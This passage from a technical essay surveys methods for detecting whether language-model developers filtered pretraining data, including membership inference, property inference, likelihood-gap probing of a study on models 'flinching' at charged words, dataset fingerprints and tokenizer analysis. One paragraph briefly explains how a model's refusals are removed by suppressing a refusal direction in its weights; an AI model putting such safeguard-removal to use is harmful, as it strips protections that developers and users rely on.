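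A narrower band around the threshold makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer pages. A large crawl might still supply enough. In *Deep Ignorance*, about 34.5 million documents contained enough listed terms to reach the classifier. If one in a thousand of them scored close to the threshold, the tester would have 34,500, more than the 12,600 needed to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations.

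*OLMo-Detect* compared near-threshold pages and found an AUC of 0.56, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take roughly 350 pages per side. But the developer had repeated those pages in training, and pages that appeared once would leave a much weaker trace.

The design also depends on having the right classifier. If the developer used a private one, pages close to the public classifier's threshold would fall on both sides of the real threshold, and the drop would be blurred or absent. If the tester has the right classifier but not the threshold, they can search for a drop along the whole scale, but they have to allow for finding one by chance. A word list has no fine scale, so the nearest equivalent is to compare pages that contain one listed term with pages that contain two, and those may differ noticeably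 in subject.

Another approach is to measure how much of the difference comes from the text alone. Zhao and colleagues did this because they had generated their held-out text themselves. They trained a model to imitate the suspect texts and used it to write new endings for passages whose real endings served as the suspect set. They then trained two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, one using only the text and the other also using the membership scores. If the second did significantly better, they concluded that the scores carried information about membership. On 16 subsets of the Pile, this test correctly identified all the training text at the 5% level with no false positives. At the looser 10% level that Maini and colleagues use, four of the 16 unseen sets would have been false positives.

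A tester could train the same two classifiers on pages that a filter would remove and pages that it would keep. This works badly when the text alone is enough to tell the two sets apart. When Zhao and colleagues used held-out text written by GPT-4, a text-only classifier could identify it almost perfectly, and their method failed to detect real training data. With 2,000 texts per set, too few to train a good imitator, Zarzecki and colleagues got only 12 of 32 answers right. They got 23 right with better imitations, which the text-only classifier could hardly distinguish from real text. The control is therefore likely to work best on groups that are already similar, such as pages on either side of a filter's threshold.

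It also has a weakness that more data won't necessarily fix. The text-only classifier is tiny, while the membership scores come from a large language model, so they may reflect differences in content that the classifier misses. The scores could then improve the predictions even if the model had trained on neither group.

Ren and colleagues compare each text with a paraphrase of itself instead of with other texts. They keep the first half of a passage, have another model reword the second half, and measure how much the tested model's loss on that half rises. The loss should rise more for training text, because the model assigns a higher probability to the original wording after a familiar opening. A tester could check whether the rise is smaller for pages that a filter would remove. This would cancel out most of the effect of subject matter, but not all of it, since technical terms are harder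 to paraphrase than everyday words. The paraphrasing model might also tone down harmful passages or refuse to reword them.

### Estimating proportions

A tester may care more about how much of the training data dealt with a subject than about particular documents. Estimating this share is called property inference. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, built a benchmark for it from ChatDoctor, a collection of patient-doctor conversations. They fine-tuned models on sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then tried to recover the percentage from each model.

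Their simpler method is to sample text from the model and count. They gave the model three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", generated 2,000 continuations of each, and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender wherever the text made it clear. Their estimate is the share of women in the output.

The other method uses shadow models, which the tester trains on data with known proportions to learn how the proportion affects a model's output. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five or six models at each of seven proportions, from 20% to 80% women. They measured how often each model used certain words, such as "his" and "ovaries", and trained a program to predict the proportion from those frequencies. They then applied the program to the model under test. The tester needs similar conversations to train on and must know how the developer trained the model.

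These are the average errors for Llama 3, in percentage points:

| Method | Trained on whole conversations | Trained only on the doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the percentage | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Sampling and counting | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3 points. Sampling worked very well when the model had learned to write the patients' messages, but no better than guessing when it had learned only to answer them. In the second case, the output still reflected Llama 3 before fine-tuning, when 62.6% of the patients it generated were women.

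In another set of 50,000 conversations, 10.6% concerned childbirth, but estimates from sampling models trained on whole conversations were off by 4.6 to 7 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 produced such conversations only 0.3% of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training suppressed the topic. If the models underproduced it for that reason, a tester looking for a filter would conclude that the data contained much less about childbirth than it did.

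Developers can also deliberately change the proportions in a model's output. In a follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used two common post-training methods, DPO and GRPO, to push a model's output towards 50% women. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and GRPO here rewarded outputs that brought the share closer to the target. For Llama 1 models trained on whole conversations, the sampling error rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO. The shadow-model error rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 and 8.2, which is still better than guessing. The models answered medical questions about as well as before. Ordinary post-training could plausibly distort proportions too, which is another reason to test the base model.

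Both benchmarks concern fine-tuning data, which is far smaller and more uniform than pretraining data. A medical question prompts a fine-tuned model to generate text like the conversations it learned from, but no single prompt represents a whole web crawl. Estimating the mix of sources in pretraining data from generated text therefore takes other methods. Shadow models would also be expensive, because following the same recipe would mean pretraining at least 35 models. Small ones would be affordable, but their relationship between word frequencies and proportions may not hold for a large model. Even an accurate estimate would give only the subject's share after filtering, not before.

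## Comparing the probabilities models give to sensitive words

Likelihood-gap probing needs neither a collection of documents nor shadow models. The tester puts a sensitive word into a sentence, finds the probability that the tested model gives it, and compares this with the probability from a reference model. For a word $w$ that follows the opening words $c$, the gap is

$$g(w,c)=\log p_{\text{reference}}(w\mid c)-\log p_{\text{tested}}(w\mid c)$$

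With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gap of 0 means both models give the word the same probability. At 0.7 nats, the tested model gives the word about half the reference model's probability, and at 2.3 nats it gives about a tenth. A filter that removed most pages containing the word should produce a positive gap, but anything else that makes the word less likely in the tested model will too.

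When a word has several tokens, the tester should add their log-probabilities instead of averaging them, because models split words differently. Suppose the tested model treats "deportation" as one token with a probability of 0.01. The reference model splits it into "deport", with a probability of 0.012, and "ation", with a probability of 0.9 after "deport". The reference model therefore gives the whole word a probability of 0.0108, close to the tested model's 0.01. But the average log-probability per token is −4.6 in the tested model and −2.3 in the reference model, so a tester who compared these averages would find a false gap of 2.3 nats.

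### The Morgin.ai study

In April 2026, the website Morgin.ai published a study of this kind, *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*. Its author, who posts as llmmadness, said in a Hacker News comment that the project began as an attempt to make money on Polymarket, a site where people can bet on which words a public figure will use. The team fine-tuned an "uncensored" model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, and planned to simulate her future briefings. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. However much they trained the model, it kept replacing her charged words with milder ones.

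The team came to suspect the model's pretraining. *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a summary on a news aggregator, quotes their claim that a safety-filtered model can avoid a charged word without refusing, because it "puts a fraction of the probability an open-data pretrain puts there". They call this lower probability the flinch.

The study put charged words into ordinary sentences and gave each of seven models, from five developers, a flinch score from 0 (no flinch) to 100. The words fell into six categories, including sexual terms, slurs, and words associated with criticism of China, America and Europe. Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, had the lowest score, and Google's Gemma-2-9B had the highest. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with its refusals removed scored no lower than the ordinary version.

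The study reports 4,442 test contexts, but four sentences for each of 1,177 words would make 4,708. The team may have dropped 266 sentences that didn't work, which would be harmless if it chose them before seeing the scores. The study also calls its seven models "pretrains", although OpenAI released one of them, gpt-oss-20b, only in post-trained form.

The Qwen result is the most interesting part of the study. People usually remove a model's refusals by finding a direction in its internal activity that accompanies refusing, then editing the weights to suppress that direction. If the charged words stay improbable after this edit, the refusal mechanism probably wasn't the cause. A Hacker News commenter found this unsurprising, since removing refusals can't make a model write smut or hate speech fluently if its training data contained little of either. The data could lack such text because the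 developer filtered it for harm, or because the developer used few web forums after their pages scored badly for quality. The edit would also leave other effects of post-training in place, and these could explain the low probabilities too.

Leavitt's vocabulary is a poor guide to filtering. In the study's opening example, "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse", the charged answer is "deportation". That word is common in news reporting, and none of the harm filters that developers have described would target it. Sexual words are a better test, because the word list used for C4 and OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 both targeted sexual content. Another commenter noticed that flinching was highest for the sexual category in the study's chart. Such filters would produce roughly this pattern, so the differences between categories may be more informative than a model's total score.

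The category about Europe also shows how easily those differences can mislead. One commenter was surprised that the Gemma models had higher flinch scores for criticism of Europe than for criticism of China or America, and guessed that Google had trained them to be open to criticism of the other two. The commenter's examples of European wrongdoing were Leopold, the Belgian king who ruled the Congo, and Amritsar, where British troops massacred Indian civilians in 1919, and both words are fairly rare. If the European category had more rare names than the others, it could score higher without any difference in filtering or post-training.

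### What probability a word "deserves"

The study defines the flinch as the difference between the probability a model gives a word and the probability the word "deserves on pure fluency grounds". A commenter asked what that second probability was. Their search for "the family faces immediate" had turned up "eviction", "grief", "challenges", "financial" and "uncertainty" as the next word, so a model that ranks one of these highest may simply be predicting well. Someone else gave the full sentence to Claude Opus 4.7, whose answer was "eviction", with a note that "deportation" could also fit.

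The example is a worse test than it looks because these models predict each word from only the words before it, which here are "The family faces immediate". The fine-tuned Qwen gave the highest probability to "financial". That might have been the start of "financial hardship", although commenters found "immediate financial without any legal recourse" absurd.

The tester can score the whole sentence by multiplying the probability of each candidate word by the probability of the ending that follows it. Suppose a model gives "financial" a probability of 0.1 and "deportation" 0.002, but gives the ending "without any legal recourse" a probability of one in a billion after "financial" and one in a million after "deportation". The products are 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 500 million, so the sentence with "deportation" is twenty times as likely under the model. A tester who compared only the next-word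 probabilities would have concluded that the model avoids "deportation".

A simpler solution is to write sentences whose earlier words already point to the charged word, such as "The judge ordered them to leave the country, and the family now faces immediate". A benchmark on GitHub, which appears to be the one used in the study, aims to do this. According to its one-line description, it tests only sentences in which the charged word is "the obvious next token". The opening example doesn't meet that standard.

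Psychologists who study reading also need to measure how predictable a word is. *Is the relationship between word probability and processing difficulty linear or logarithmic?* (2021) distinguishes two measures. One is the word's probability estimated from a collection of text, either by counting short word sequences or by training a language model. The other, cloze probability, is the share of people who fill a gap in a sentence with that word. The choice of measure may explain why Brothers and Kuperberg, who used cloze probability, found that reading difficulty rises linearly as predictability falls, while other researchers had found a logarithmic relationship.

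Neither word counts nor cloze probability can establish the probability a charged word "deserves". Counts depend on which text the tester chooses. Cloze probability, the share of people who fill a blank with a given word, avoids that problem but is too coarse for the words that matter here. If a word's true probability is 0.002, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 participants will write it. At 0.02, the chance is still 13%. Participants may also avoid writing slurs and sexual words in front of a researcher.

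A tester looking for filtering wants to know how the probability a model gives a word differs from the probability the same model would have given it without the filter. This doesn't require knowing the right probability for the word. Outsiders who have no unfiltered version of the model have to use another developer's model as the reference.

### Open data and unfiltered data

Morgin.ai compared models suspected of having filtered training data with "open-data" models, but public corpora can also be filtered. C4 and Dolma, for example, were both filtered for harmful text. A reference model trained on either corpus would already give low probabilities to the affected words, so the comparison would hide part of the effect of a similar filter.

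The opposite error is also possible with the Pile. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) describes it as a curated collection of 22 smaller datasets. Its creators included Wikipedia three times and took its web pages from 22 randomly chosen chunks of the 3,679 extracted from Common Crawl. The Pile also contains court opinions, so Pythia may have learned to expect words like "deportation" more strongly than a model trained mainly on web pages. If the Pile uses a word in a given context twice as often as the unfiltered web does, an unfiltered web model could show a gap of about 0.7 nats relative to Pythia.

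The date of the data also matters, because the Pile ends in 2020 and people's choice of words changes. One commenter on the study mentioned that the American football player Harrison Butker said "homemaker" instead of "housewife" even in a speech where he was trying hard to defy political correctness. If writers increasingly choose milder words, a model trained on newer text will give sensitive words lower probabilities than Pythia does. It would then appear to flinch even if its developer had removed nothing.

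Cheng and colleagues say that perplexities can't be compared between unrelated models because their data and training differ. The gap on a single word has the same problem because it uses the same log-probabilities, and averaging over thousands of sentences doesn't remove the problem.

### Subtracting the gap on neutral words

The most useful criticism of the study came from mort96, a commenter in the copy of the Hacker News thread on frontpage. mort96 suggested scoring words that no developer would want to suppress, such as "sausage", "juice", "cauliflower" and "burrito". If a model appears to flinch at these words too, then 0 isn't the right score for a model that doesn't flinch. In the thread, llmmadness didn't answer this criticism or the question about what probability a word deserves. Asked about the choice of categories, and whether the slurs included "honkey" and "gringo", llmmadness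 replied only that "it's all in the repo", meaning the published benchmark.

Neutral words can do more than check the zero point. The tester can subtract their average gap from that of the sensitive words:

$$G=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(w,c)\in S}g(w,c)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(v,c)\in N}g(v,c)$$

Here $S$ is the set of sensitive words with their sentences, and $N$ is a set of neutral words that are about equally frequent in ordinary text. In this invented example, the words also start from the same probability in the reference model:

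| Words | Reference model | Tested model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive word | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.3 nats |
| Matched neutral words | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.6 nats |

The sensitive word has become ten times less likely, but the neutral words have also become five times less likely, for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. The remaining factor of two, or 0.7 nats, could be due to a filter.

Neutral words could easily lose that much if the tested model is more confident. Suppose the reference model gives its most likely next word a probability of 0.5, and the tested model gives the same word 0.9. The probability left for all other words falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If their proportions stay the same, each becomes one fifth as likely, a gap of 1.6 nats. A better model may well be more confident, so without the correction a tester could mistake improvement for filtering.

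Putting both words in the same sentence removes this effect. For a sensitive word $w$ and a neutral word $v$ that could both follow $c$, the corrected gap is

$$G=\log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(w\mid c)}{p_{\text{reference}}(v\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{tested}}(w\mid c)}{p_{\text{tested}}(v\mid c)}$$

If a change in confidence lowers the probabilities of both words by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. In the example, the reference model gives the two words equal probability and the tested model gives the sensitive word half the probability of the other, so $G$ is again 0.7. For "The family faces immediate", the tester might compare "deportation" with "eviction". Suitable comparison words are harder to find for slurs.

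Matching for frequency matters because a model's probabilities depend partly on how common the words are. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) cite an influential proposal that the probability a model gives a whole sentence largely reflects how acceptable the sentence is, but that word frequency and sentence length also affect it. Two models may differ more on rare words than on common ones, depending on how much text each was trained on. A fair control for "Amritsar" would therefore be another Indian city that appears about as often but that people don't associate with a massacre.

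### Choosing the control words

Two equally frequent words can come from different parts of the web. A slur might appear mostly on forums and a food word mostly on recipe sites. If the developer used few forum pages because of their poor quality, the model would give a lower probability to the slur but not to the food word. Li and colleagues' quality filter for CuraWeb, for example, cut pages from online communities much more heavily than average.

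The choice of control words can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose a slur has a gap of 2.3 nats, and the tester tries three sets of equally frequent control words. The last column converts the remaining gap $G$ into a share of text removed, assuming that a model's probabilities follow how often each word comes next in its training data. If a filter removes a share $r$ of the passages where an opening continues with the slur, and leaves the other continuations alone, then $r$ is about $1-e^{-G}$ for an uncommon word.

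| Control words | Their gap | Gap left for the filter | Implied share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.3 nats | 90% |
| Food words | 0.2 nats | 2.1 nats | 88% |
| Harmless forum slang | 1.6 nats | 0.7 nats | 50% |
| Mild insults from the same forums | 2.0 nats | 0.3 nats | 26% |

The food words show that the models are reasonably comparable on everyday vocabulary, but they don't account for the missing forum pages. Using harmless slang as the control does account for them, and lowers the estimate to 50%. Using mild insults probably corrects too much, because a toxicity filter would have removed some of the pages that contain them, so subtracting their gap would also subtract part of the filter's effect. A tester should report results for several sets of controls and distrust a conclusion that holds for only one.

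The percentages are rough even with the right controls. Models can learn a word's use from relatively few examples, so a filter could remove most of them and leave only a small gap in probability. Document filters also remove the text around the word. If a sentence's opening occurs only on pornographic pages, a filter could remove the opening and all its continuations, and the tested model would have to guess from similar sentences elsewhere. Sentences in ordinary language are better for this test because their openings will survive almost any filter.

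Chance errors are a smaller problem. Morgin.ai's 1,177 words would average about 196 per category. If corrected gaps vary between words with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the average for one category has a standard error of about 0.11 nats, so a true gap of 0.7 nats would be easy to detect. The tester should count words rather than sentences in this calculation, because four sentences about the same word are likely to give similar results.

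A small standard error shows that the gap is real, but not that a filter caused it. To see how large such gaps get without a filter, the tester could compute the corrected gap for nineteen neutral categories, such as farming, chess, knitting and gaming slang, in the same way as for the sexual words. If the sexual category were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap of the twenty. If farming or chess also showed a gap of 0.7 nats, a gap of that size would be no evidence of a harm filter.

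No one appears to have published a replication of Morgin.ai's study with controls like these. The paired models from *Deep Ignorance* would be a good place to start. A tester could compare terms on the published blocklist with equally common biology terms not on it, first using the unfiltered model from the pair as the reference and then using Pythia. The difference between the two results would measure the error from using an unrelated reference model. Because the filter is known, the tester could also check how well the corrected gap predicts the share of each term's documents that the filter removed.

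### Dated versions of the same page

*Dated Data* uses a comparison with built-in controls. Cheng and colleagues wanted to find a model's effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia, meaning the date of the version that best matches what the model learned, which can differ from the cutoff a developer announces. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.

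The subject, style and most of the wording stay the same from month to month. If a model has lower perplexity on the March 2020 version of the page about Liverpool than on the version from March 2018, the familiarity of Liverpool as a subject can't be the explanation. Cheng and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results in each month, for example where a page had briefly become a redirect, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages $P_t$ to run from 0 to 1:

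$$\text{relative perplexity}_t=\frac{P_t-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

Suppose one model has perplexities of 10, 9 and 11 on three versions of the pages, and a weaker model has 20, 18 and 22. Rescaling turns both sets into 0.5, 0 and 1, so both point to the second version. This removes the effect of the weaker model's generally higher perplexity, much as subtracting the gap on neutral words removes general differences between two models.

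Cheng and colleagues also checked the results against the training data. They searched nearly 4 trillion tokens from several open training sets for text resembling the Wikipedia pages, and matched each copy they found to the closest monthly version. The perplexity curves often disagreed with what the developers had deliberately included:

| Model | Wikipedia copy the developer included | Version with the lowest perplexity |
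|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo | March 2020 | About March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | 2019 |
| FalconRW | None | About January 2020 |

For the three models trained on the Pile, the method found the right month. RedPajama's developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model matched versions about four years older. Cheng and colleagues traced such mismatches to the large amount of old text in new Common Crawl snapshots and to deduplication, which often misses copies that differ slightly. As a result, many older versions of a page can outweigh one recent version. A tester who saw only RedPajama's curve might have concluded that its developers had left out recent Wikipedia pages.

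FalconRW's developers excluded all of wikipedia.org from its training data because they meant the data to be used alongside other high-quality sources. The model's perplexity still had a clear low point between roughly late 2019 and early 2021, because other websites had copied Wikipedia's text. This is direct evidence that a model can learn a site's content even when a URL list blocks the site. Behaviour that looks like training on Wikipedia therefore can't show that the developer allowed wikipedia.org through the filter.

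Model size made little difference to the date. Smaller Pythia models had more uneven curves than larger ones, but the low point came in the same place, and the same was true of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. This suggests that outsiders can rely on some comparisons within a model across sizes, even where raw perplexities don't hold up.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second test on *New York Times* articles, using 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected. But each month's set contains different articles, so this test lacks the close matching of the Wikipedia one. The rise also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the sudden change in what the news covered could have raised perplexity by itself.

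The rescaling stretches every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a tiny dip in perplexity looks as deep as a large one. The position of the low point is still meaningful, but its depth no longer helps a tester estimate how much text a filter removed. For that, the tester would have to keep the differences in log-probability, as the corrected gap does.

Wikipedia's edit history could help detect whether a developer filtered pages with a word list. Suppose an editor adds a second blocklisted term to a page in June 2019. A filter that removes pages with two such terms would keep copies from before the edit and remove later ones, so the model should be unusually good at predicting the older wording. The tester would compare such pages with others that gained an equally rare but unlisted term in the same month. If the model assigns the older wording a higher relative probability on the first set of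 pages, a word list is a likely reason. The method would need many such edits, and it would work only if the developer had collected copies from both before and after them and had not exempted Wikipedia from the filter as a trusted source.

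## Reading the training mix from generated text and vocabulary

Likelihood-gap probing depends on words that the tester chooses in advance. A tester can instead let a base model generate text freely and check which known datasets the output resembles. Mansour and Heckel use the term "fingerprint" for the features that distinguish one dataset's text from another's. If the output has the fingerprint of a public dataset, the tester can look up that dataset's filters instead of inferring them.

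### Fingerprints in filtered web text

C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their developers used similar filtering rules and deduplication. Mansour and Heckel trained a 160-million-parameter classifier on 160 million tokens from each dataset. It matched 74.8% of unseen passages to the right dataset, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, it scored about 88%, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

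To find out what the classifier was picking up, they trained new classifiers on altered versions of the C4 and FineWeb passages. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original passages | 87.4% |
| Reworded by GPT-4o-mini, sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| Reworded more freely | 79.5% |
| Reworded with as little formatting as possible | 66.0% |
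| Original words without line breaks, lists or other formatting | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Formatting accounts for much of the fingerprint, and a harm filter doesn't change the formatting of the pages it keeps. The word counts still differ, but quality rules and deduplication affect those too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a harm filter alone would leave a recognisable fingerprint. Researchers could test this on C4, which exists with and without its word-list filter.

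Text generated by a model retains features that distinguish the dataset it was trained on. Mansour and Heckel tested three base models, each trained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a smaller model on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages. They generated 8,192 samples from each model, starting each sample from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of these samples to the correct dataset, compared with 89.76% for the original texts.

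This was easier than telling C4 from FineWeb, because DCLM-Baseline has unusual line breaks and FineWeb-Edu is mostly about science and education. The starting tokens also came from the openings of each model's training documents, which an outsider wouldn't have.

### Detecting a missing source

Most models train on several sources, so Mansour and Heckel also tried to estimate each source's share of the training data. They used two 1.3-billion-parameter models from the SlimPajama project, one trained on seven sources and the other on four (books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia). They generated 2,048 samples from each model and used the share of samples assigned to each source as the estimate. Most estimates were close to the true shares.

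The four-source model had not trained on arXiv, Stack Exchange or C4. When applied to this model, the seven-source classifier assigned almost no samples to arXiv or Stack Exchange, but it assigned some to C4 because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl and reads much like the rest. A tester may therefore be able to notice that a whole, distinctive source is missing. Harm filters are closer to the C4 case, because they usually remove some pages from a crawl and keep similar ones.

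The classifier's candidate datasets also need to include the ones the model was trained on. The classifier has to assign every sample to one of its candidates, so it will match text learned from a private dataset to the most similar public one. The method also needs a true base model, because an assistant given a single token tends to reply with something like "Hello, how can I help you?"

Mansour and Heckel acknowledge that their classifier struggles with datasets that contain the same sources in different proportions. If a filter cuts forum pages from 10% of the data to 5%, the remaining forum pages look the same as before, so a tester can't tell from any single passage whether the filter was applied. Only the share of forum pages has changed, and the tester must estimate that share accurately to detect the change.

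In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) try to improve such estimates by correcting for the classifier's mistakes. The correction extends the one for a membership test with known error rates to several categories. They measure how often the classifier confuses each pair of sources, then find the mixture that best explains its labels. The estimate's score is 100% minus half the sum of the errors on all sources. The estimate for LLaMA-1 7B scored 95.1% with six categories, but only 42.4% when C4 and Common Crawl were counted separately.

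High scores can hide large errors on small sources. These are the real and estimated shares for three generations of OLMo models, in percent:

| Source | OLMo 1B, real | Estimate | OLMo 2, real | Estimate | Olmo 3, real | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.1 | 84.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| GitHub | 13.4 | 12.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 8.3 |
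| Books | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 3.4 |
| arXiv | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The method scores 89.2% on OLMo 2, but guessing that all the data came from the web would have scored 95.5%. For OLMo 1B, the estimates for arXiv and Stack Exchange are close to zero although the model trained on both, so a tester could wrongly conclude that the developer had left them out. Before treating a near-zero estimate as a sign that a source is absent, the tester should check that the method finds that source in comparable models known to have trained on it.

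Luo and colleagues also ran a test closer to detecting a harm filter. They trained small GPT-2 models in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens came from a collection of toxic text, and estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates are in the right order, but each is two to three points too high. They report no result for a model without the added text, but if the error is similar, such a model would appear to have trained on 2% or 3% toxic text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed no more than about 4% of sentences, so an error of this size could hide most of a filter's effect.

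### What a tokenizer's merge list records

An estimate from generated text describes the data after filtering. To learn what a filter removed, a tester also needs evidence about the data before filtering. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may supply some. Developers usually build it from a sample of text before they train the model, and many publish it even for closed models so that customers can estimate their costs.

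Nearly all recent language models use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the merging until the vocabulary is large enough. The published list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests the sample contained a lot of code.

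Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to estimate how much of the sample came from each category. Suppose the sample contained only English and code, and that these pairs occur at the following rates per 1,000 bytes:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 25 | 5 |
| semicolon and line break | 0 | 15 |
| "o" and "u" | 12 | 2 |

Let $\alpha$ be the share of code in the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" before the semicolon pair, then $25(1-\alpha)+5\alpha \ge 15\alpha$, so the share was at most 71%. If it merged the semicolon pair before "ou", then $15\alpha \ge 12(1-\alpha)+2\alpha$, so the share was at least 48%. Each further merge can narrow the range.

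In general, with shares $\alpha_i$ for the categories and $c^{(t)}_{i,p}$ for how often pair $p$ occurs in category $i$ just before step $t$, the chosen pair $m_t$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,m_t} \ge \sum_i \alpha_i\, c^{(t)}_{i,p} \quad \text{for every other pair } p$$

The tester gets the counts from their own samples of each category. These samples differ slightly from the developer's text, so there may be no set of shares that satisfies every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate the inequalities least.

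The method's typical error was about 0.015 percentage points on tokenizers built from known mixtures of ten languages. It rose to about 1.7 points when the counts came from Wikipedia but the tokenizers came from general web text. For five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the error was about 1.3 points, because these share most of their vocabulary. The tests did not include a category like pornography or weapons research. A subject that makes up less than 1% of the text would probably be hard to measure this way.

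The method estimates that 39.0% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, up from 3.2% for GPT-3.5. For Llama 3, Meta kept GPT-3.5's merges and added 27,744 more. The method estimates that the text used to learn the new merges was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code, but Meta reports that just over 5% of Llama 3's pretraining data was non-English. Meta apparently chose text for the new merges to improve coverage of other languages, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the model trained on.

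The mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's training data is even clearer for the first LLaMA. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer was trained on 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages, but LLaMA's developers reported that the model's training data was 4.5% books and 82% web pages. A tester who took the tokenizer's text as a record of the data before filtering would wrongly conclude that a filter had removed most of the books.

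*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a narrower question, whether a particular dataset was used to train the tokenizer. Its most successful attacks compare the target tokenizer with shadow tokenizers, which the tester builds from known data. These attacks work better for larger datasets. Even a correct answer would not show whether the developer later trained the model on that dataset.

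### Tokens the model hardly ever saw

Sometimes a tokenizer's vocabulary includes tokens that were rare in the model's training data. A string has to be fairly common in the tokenizer's text to become a token, so the two datasets must have differed, and filtering is one possible reason. A developer who built the tokenizer from raw web text and then removed pornography before training the model could leave pornographic phrases in the vocabulary that the model never learned to use.

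Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these under-trained tokens and show how to find them from a model's weights. The model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In many models, training shrinks every vector slightly at each step, and only tokens that appear in the text get updates that counteract this. The vector of an absent token therefore shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by signs like this, took the most suspicious 2% and asked the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. On an early OLMo model, whose developers supplied the real token counts, the ranking followed those counts closely.

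Models that share a tokenizer make the best comparison. GPT-NeoX's developers trained both its tokenizer and the model on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens. OLMo 1.7 used essentially the same tokenizer but trained on Dolma, and it had 178. The method clearly detected the change of data. Dolma's developers filtered for toxicity, but OLMo's under-trained tokens included many odd combinations of punctuation, which suggests differences in sources or formatting rather than toxicity filtering.

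Reusing another developer's tokenizer can thus leave tokens under-trained without any filtering. The gpt-oss tokenizer is also partly reused. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, it extends GPT-4o's tokenizer, while the model's training text focused on science, coding and general knowledge. A phrase could be rare in that text because of this focus, even if no filter removed it.

The merging process itself leaves unused tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer had to create a token for "TheNitrome" before it could create one for the username "TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the shorter one almost never appears on its own, however often the username occurs.

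A single document can also put a string into the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one file that repeated a long variable name made of misspelt placeholder Latin. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) found that, of the most suspicious 2% of StarCoder2's tokens, 44% were all or part of a variable or function name. When they built their own tokenizer, the name of one software project produced several useless tokens within the first 5,000 merges. Deduplication could easily make such a token rare in training, because it removes the repetition that made the string common.

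A tester looking for a harm filter should discard fragments and strings that come from a single source, then compare sensitive tokens with neutral ones that entered the vocabulary at about the same point. If far more of the sensitive tokens than the neutral ones are under-trained, a reused tokenizer or random variation is a less likely explanation. But a quality filter that removed spam would produce the same pattern.

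### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

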